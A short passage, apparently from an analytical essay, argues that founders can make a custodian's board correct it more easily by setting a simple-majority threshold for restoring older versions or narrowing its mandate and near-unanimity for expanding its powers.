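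The founders could lower $c$ without lowering $q$ much by setting different voting thresholds for different corrections. A simple majority of the board could restore an older tested version or narrow the mandate, while adding a power or changing whom the custodian protects could require nearly every vote. A movement of disappointed elites could still abuse the easier procedure to weaken a sound custodian during a real emergency, but a faction has much less to gain from restoring the founders' version than from writing its own.
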